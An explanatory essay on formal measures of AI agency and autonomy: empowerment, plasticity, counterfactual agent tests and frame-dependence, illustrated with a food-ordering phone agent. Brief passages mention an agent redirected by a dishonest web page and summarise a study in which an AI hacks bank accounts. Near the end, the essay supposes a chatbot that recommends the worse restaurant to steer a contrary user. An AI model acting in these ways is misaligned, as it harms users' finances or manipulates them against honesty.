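The measure treats the agent's actions as a message and its later observations as the message received. Empowerment is the most information that could get through:

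E = max I(A; S)

A is a sequence of actions and S is what the agent senses afterwards. I(A; S) is their *mutual information*, the average number of bits that S reveals about A. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The maximum is taken over every possible way of choosing the actions, so the formula describes what the agent could do rather than what it usually does.

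The formula becomes much simpler in a deterministic world, where each sequence of actions has exactly one result. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in an introduction that is also titled *Empowerment*, show that only the number of distinguishable results, N, then matters:

E = log₂ N

Suppose every order on a delivery app has one of eight curries, one of four side dishes and one of four drinks. That makes 8 × 4 × 4 = 128 possible orders.

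| System | Results it can reach | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| A macro that always fills the same basket | 1 | 0 bits |
| An agent that can fill any basket | 128 | 7 bits |
| An agent that can fill any basket and choose whether to pay | 256 | 8 bits |

Real actions sometimes go wrong, which lowers the score. If an agent chooses between two buttons and hits the wrong one in a fraction e of cases, its empowerment is:

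E = 1 + e log₂ e + (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

An agent that never makes an error has 1 bit of control. With a 10% error rate it has about 0.53 bits, and with a 50% error rate it has none, because its choice no longer affects the result.

The score depends on how many different outcomes an agent can produce, regardless of how much they matter to the user. Permission to pay adds one bit to the phone agent's score, the same as if the restaurant offered eight drinks instead of four. An agent that can write any whole number from 0 to 999 in each of ten spreadsheet cells has about 100 bits, even if it can't spend any money.

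Researchers can partly correct for this by choosing which parts of the future count, as in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026). If only the user's bank balance counts, an agent that can only fill baskets scores 0 bits and one that can also pay scores at least 1 bit. However, someone still has to decide that money matters and drinks don't, because the mathematics doesn't determine what should count.

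The original measure also leaves out any effect the agent can't sense. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of a neurosurgeon who notices that a patient can make a particular brain cell fire. That ability doesn't count towards the patient's empowerment if the patient never perceives the result. By the same rule, if a harness hid every sign that a payment had gone through, permission to make payments would add nothing to the agent's empowerment, although the user would still lose the money. Anyone concerned about harm would do better to count changes in the environment itself.

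### The random clicker

A program could pick one of the 128 baskets at random and then toss a coin to decide whether to pay. It could reach the same 256 results as the paying agent, so it would also have 8 bits of empowerment. Salge and colleagues explain that empowerment measures an agent's potential to change its future, whether or not the agent uses that potential.

The clicker could do everything the agent could, and it never asks for approval, but it isn't pursuing the goal of getting someone dinner. If agents have to pursue goals, then a large amount of control isn't enough to make a system an agent.

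One possible remedy is to measure what a system does instead. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) define *effective empowerment* as the mutual information between an agent's actual choices and later states of the environment, averaged over the states it encounters. They tested the measure on text versions of simple games, where they could compute the true value to check their estimate.

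In a game on a small grid, an agent had very little effective empowerment when fixed boxes trapped it in two squares, more when it had a way out, and more still when it could push the boxes. In Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between three rods, the agent's effective empowerment fell further below the theoretical maximum when the number of disks increased from three to five, and its success at the puzzle fell too. Effective empowerment correlated strongly with average performance on web and tool-use tasks.

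This is good evidence that the measure tracks ability, but a random clicker could still score well. If a whole order counts as one action, the clicker's random choices produce 256 equally likely results, and its effective empowerment is the full 8 bits. An agent that reliably orders the same curry for the same user scores 0, because its choices never vary. It would score well only if researchers gave it many different requests, which is how Song and colleagues got varied behaviour from their agents. In longer tasks, the clicker would probably do worse, because random taps would often undo one another or have no useful effect.

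The clicker also differs from the agent because it ignores the screen. In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) define *plasticity* as the extent to which an agent's observations influence its actions. They suggest that a system is an agent if and only if it has some plasticity and some empowerment. The clicker has no plasticity, and the macro has neither plasticity nor empowerment.

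"Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment" proves that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment over it. It is useful for an agent to change course when a restaurant closes, but the same openness lets a dishonest web page redirect it. Developers can try to make an agent respond to the closed restaurant and ignore the dishonest page, but a system that responds to nothing isn't an agent in this sense.

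A thermostat passes this test, as it does Franklin and Graesser's. Anyone who wants to exclude thermostats needs a stricter one.

### Would it act differently if its actions had other effects?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change how it chooses actions if its actions affected the world differently. A company that sets prices meets this definition because it would charge a different price if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to cost. A rock that happens to block a pipe does not, even if it is the perfect size to stop the water, because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

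Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. There is cheese in the right-hand square with a probability of 90% and in the left-hand one otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse slides the wrong way 25% of the time. Its chance of getting the cheese is:

- if it goes right, 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%
- if it goes left, 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 30%

The mouse should go right. If an experimenter usually puts the cheese on the left, and the mouse has had time to learn this, it should go left. It should also switch if the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way. A mouse that switches in these cases is choosing its direction because of where that direction leads.

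The same experiments can show what the mouse wants. Suppose the experimenter delivers the cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up. A mouse that wants cheese should stop adjusting to the ice, because its position no longer affects whether it gets any. If it kept adjusting, it would seem to care about the position itself.

How much a system can change doesn't determine whether it is an agent. If the mouse can see where it ends up, its empowerment is only about 0.19 bits, because it has two options and its choice goes wrong a quarter of the time. It still passes the test, while the random clicker, with 8 bits, fails.

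Suppose the delivery app's developer moves the "Confirm" button and puts "Cancel" in its old place. The macro taps the old position and cancels the order. An agent reads the new screen and taps "Confirm" in its new position. The macro's owner would probably notice that dinner hadn't arrived and record a new version, so the macro and its owner together would adapt. Kenton and colleagues make the same point about thermostats. If someone rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, an existing thermostat would still turn it on when the room was cold. But its designers would have built it differently had they known, so the thermostat counts as an agent only together with the process that created it.

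The agent's success with the moved button does not prove that it is autonomous, because it may only have followed a fixed rule such as "tap whatever is labelled Confirm". A thermostat also acts differently when its input changes. A harder test would keep the labels and swap what the buttons do. A capable agent would presumably tap "Confirm", see the order disappear, and then try something else.

Even then, it is unclear whether the agent's policy has changed. Kenton and colleagues say that a trained system generally isn't an agent by itself if its policy is frozen. A language model's internal settings don't normally change during a task. The policy π takes the whole history as input, so one could say that the same policy received a longer history and gave a different answer. But someone looking only at which button the agent prefers would say that its policy changed.

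The test has other limits:

- The system has to be able to learn about the change. An agent that never sees the result of its tap can't adapt, however capable it is.
- The formal proof assumes that agents always make the best choice available. Real agents misread screens, so an experimenter might mistake a clumsy agent for a system with no goal.
- The method can't always separate two agents that want the same thing. In an example with a person and a helpful robot, it assigned all of their decisions to a single agent. A user and a phone assistant that both want the user to get dinner would raise the same problem.
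- The result depends on which variables the experimenter includes. If the model of the situation leaves out a decision, the method can label one of its effects as the decision instead.

### Agency as a way of describing a system

The philosopher Daniel Dennett approached agency through prediction. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto et al., 2025) summarises his three "stances". From the *physical stance*, people predict what a system will do from its physical properties. From the *design stance*, they predict from what it was built to do. From the *intentional stance*, they treat it as having beliefs and desires and predict what it would do given those.

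Nobody could predict a phone agent's next tap from the electrical charges in a chip. But someone who assumes that the agent "wants" to order a curry and "believes" that the usual restaurant is closed can predict that it will look for another restaurant. The design stance works better for the macro, because knowing that it taps a fixed point lets a person predict its mistake when the button moves, while assuming that it "wants" dinner does not.

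Under the intentional stance, a system is an agent if it is useful to treat it as one. This avoids arguments about what goes on inside the system, but usefulness depends on who is predicting its behavior. A macro's programmer doesn't need to talk about the macro's desires, while a child watching the screen might find the idea helpful. Kenton and colleagues describe their test as an alternative to the intentional stance or a more precise version of it, because it replaces the judgment of usefulness with an experiment.

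Abel and colleagues argue that the difficulty is general and that any measurement of agency depends on a *reference frame*, meaning a set of choices that the observer has to make first. They start from a definition under which an agent has four properties, and argue that each one depends on such a choice:

- An agent is separate from its surroundings. But the boundary of a phone agent could enclose the model alone, the model and its harness, or the whole phone.
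- An agent is the source of its own actions. But the apparent source depends on which causes the observer considers. A scheduled order might begin with the timer or with the user who set it.
- An agent has a goal. But any behaviour is consistent with some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20°C could have the goal of setting it to 20°C.
- An agent adapts. But an observer has to decide which changes in behaviour count, as in the case of the swapped buttons.

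Even the macro's score of 0 bits depends on what counts as part of the system. If the recording is included, the system can reach only one result. But empowerment is calculated as if the system could choose its actions freely, so if the system is only the playback program and the recording is its current policy, the same software could fill any basket and scores at least 7 bits.

The idea has a parallel outside AI. *Agency in Physics* (2020) presents agency as a way of describing events that leaves out some of their physical causes. A physicist may say that an agent compresses a gas by pushing a piston. The physicist could also describe the person's push as one physical system acting on another, as when wind compresses air by driving it down a mountainside.

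*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that frame-dependence would make agency a matter of perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. It proposes instead to sort systems into three classes by how they process information internally, and restricts genuine agency to the highest class. This would settle some disputes about goals, but an investigator would still have to decide first where the system ends. For a phone agent, that means deciding whether the harness is part of the system.

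Another problem with the objection is that a result can depend on a frame and still be objective. A train passenger is still relative to the train and moving relative to the track, but observers who use the same frame can agree on the passenger's speed. Similarly, once an experimenter has fixed the boundary, the variables and the kind of change that counts, the macro fails the button test for every observer.

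Abel and colleagues overstate their case, though, when they call the choice of frame arbitrary, because the purpose of the question often narrows it. Their argument is philosophical, not a formal proof, and they leave open which ways of choosing a frame are defensible. Someone deciding whether to leave a phone agent alone with a credit card should include the harness, because the harness carries out the taps. A researcher comparing two models in the same harness has good reason to leave it out.

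### How much is enough?

An autonomous agent needs some control. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say explicitly that a system that can't affect anything isn't an agent. But any threshold above zero is hard to defend. A threshold of 1 bit would exclude the mouse and include the random clicker. A threshold of 7.5 bits would separate the agent that can pay from the one that can't, but the second would cross it as soon as the restaurant added four drinks. Counting only the bank balance would avoid this, but the threshold would then measure financial risk, which is worth regulating whether or not the system is autonomous.

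Another answer is that autonomy is a matter of degree. This fits the evidence better, provided that autonomy is measured separately from an agent's other properties. Lassiter and Bent separate it from environmental interaction, much as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel separate it from efficacy. On separate scales, an agent that gains permission to make payments becomes more powerful but not more autonomous if its user approves every payment.

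People's ordinary judgements may be less gradual. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), about 160 people read a story in which an AI system hacks bank accounts and causes financial losses. The story had three versions, which differed in who chose the goal and who chose the means. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much the AI and its user had caused the outcome.

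| Who decided | AI's rating as a cause | User's rating as a cause |
|---|---|---|
| The user chose the goal and told the AI to hack | 62.2 | 82.0 |
| The user asked for money and the AI chose to hack | 79.5 | 50.9 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the means | 78.1 | 48.0 |

The AI did the hacking in every version, so its power was the same throughout. The ratings changed sharply when it chose the means, but hardly at all when it also chose the goal. The participants seem to have cared mainly about whether the AI had worked out for itself how to reach the goal. However, three versions of one crime can't establish a general rule, and judgements about causing harm aren't the same as judgements about autonomy.

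A third answer is that an agent is autonomous if it acts independently within whatever scope it has. Foster notes that every working agent is limited by its interfaces, permissions and computing power, and says its agency lies in the courses of action it generates within those limits. By this definition, a phone agent can be autonomous in choosing a meal but not in paying for it. Many human jobs are similar, such as that of a restaurant chef who may have complete freedom over the menu but no say in the rent.

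This answer also has to require that the scope contain a real choice and that the system's choice depend on what its actions will do. Without these two conditions, the macro would be perfectly autonomous within its scope of one basket. The phone agent meets both when it picks a meal. The macro meets neither, and the random clicker fails the second.

The other restriction is that the task has to set the scope in advance. Otherwise, a company could define any agent's scope as "everything it does without asking" and call it fully autonomous. Even an agent that asks before every tap would qualify, since its scope would be empty. Gemini, for example, can independently complete the task of filling a basket, but not the task of getting dinner delivered, because it stops at the checkout.

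With these restrictions, independence within a scope is the most useful of the three answers. It allows for degrees, since an agent may make some of a task's decisions alone and leave others to its user. It also explains why nobody can find the right minimum number of bits. The amount of control determines how much an agent's independence matters, so an agent with access to a bank account needs closer supervision than one working in an empty spreadsheet, even if both are equally autonomous.

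### A chatbot that acts only through its user

A chatbot with no tools may still determine what its user eats if it recommends a restaurant, a dish and a drink, and the user places the order by hand.

The chatbot could have a good deal of control if we measure control by its effects. Suppose it recommends one of two restaurants, and the user follows the advice 90% of the time and picks the other restaurant the rest of the time. The chatbot then has about 0.53 bits of control over the choice, as much as an agent that taps one of two buttons and hits the wrong one 10% of the time. If the user always followed the advice, the chatbot would have as much control as an agent using a reliable touchscreen. Under the original definition of empowerment, the chatbot would have this control only if it could find out what the user ordered, which requires the user to report back.

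The chatbot may also pass the test for agency. If a capable model were asked to get a user a good meal and learned that the user always chose the opposite of what it recommended, it might start recommending the worse restaurant. It would then be adapting its words to their effect on what the user eats. A model that kept recommending the better restaurant would fail the test in this case, although it might only be refusing to mislead the user.

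Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give ChatGPT-3.5 an efficacy score of 2 because it can influence people's thinking and decisions but can't act online without them. They also give it an autonomy score of 2 because it writes its answers by itself but needs a person to start each task and check the results.

Carro and Lagnado tested something close to this case by swapping the roles in their story, so that the AI gave the instructions and a person did the hacking. In one version the AI told the person to hack bank accounts, and in the other it asked only for money and the person chose to hack. Participants consistently judged the person to be more of a cause than the AI. When the AI had been the one following an instruction to hack, they had rated its user as the greater cause. They apparently expected a person to be able to refuse.

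That expectation is reasonable when the user reads a suggestion and considers whether to follow it. Because the user decides whether to place each order, the chatbot influences dinner but has autonomy only over what it writes.

The case becomes harder to judge as the user pays less attention. Someone who copies every suggestion into the delivery app without reading it is in much the same position as someone who approves an agent's requests out of habit. If we judge autonomy only by who places the order, the chatbot has none and an agent with standing permission has a great deal, even if both users would have accepted whatever the software chose.
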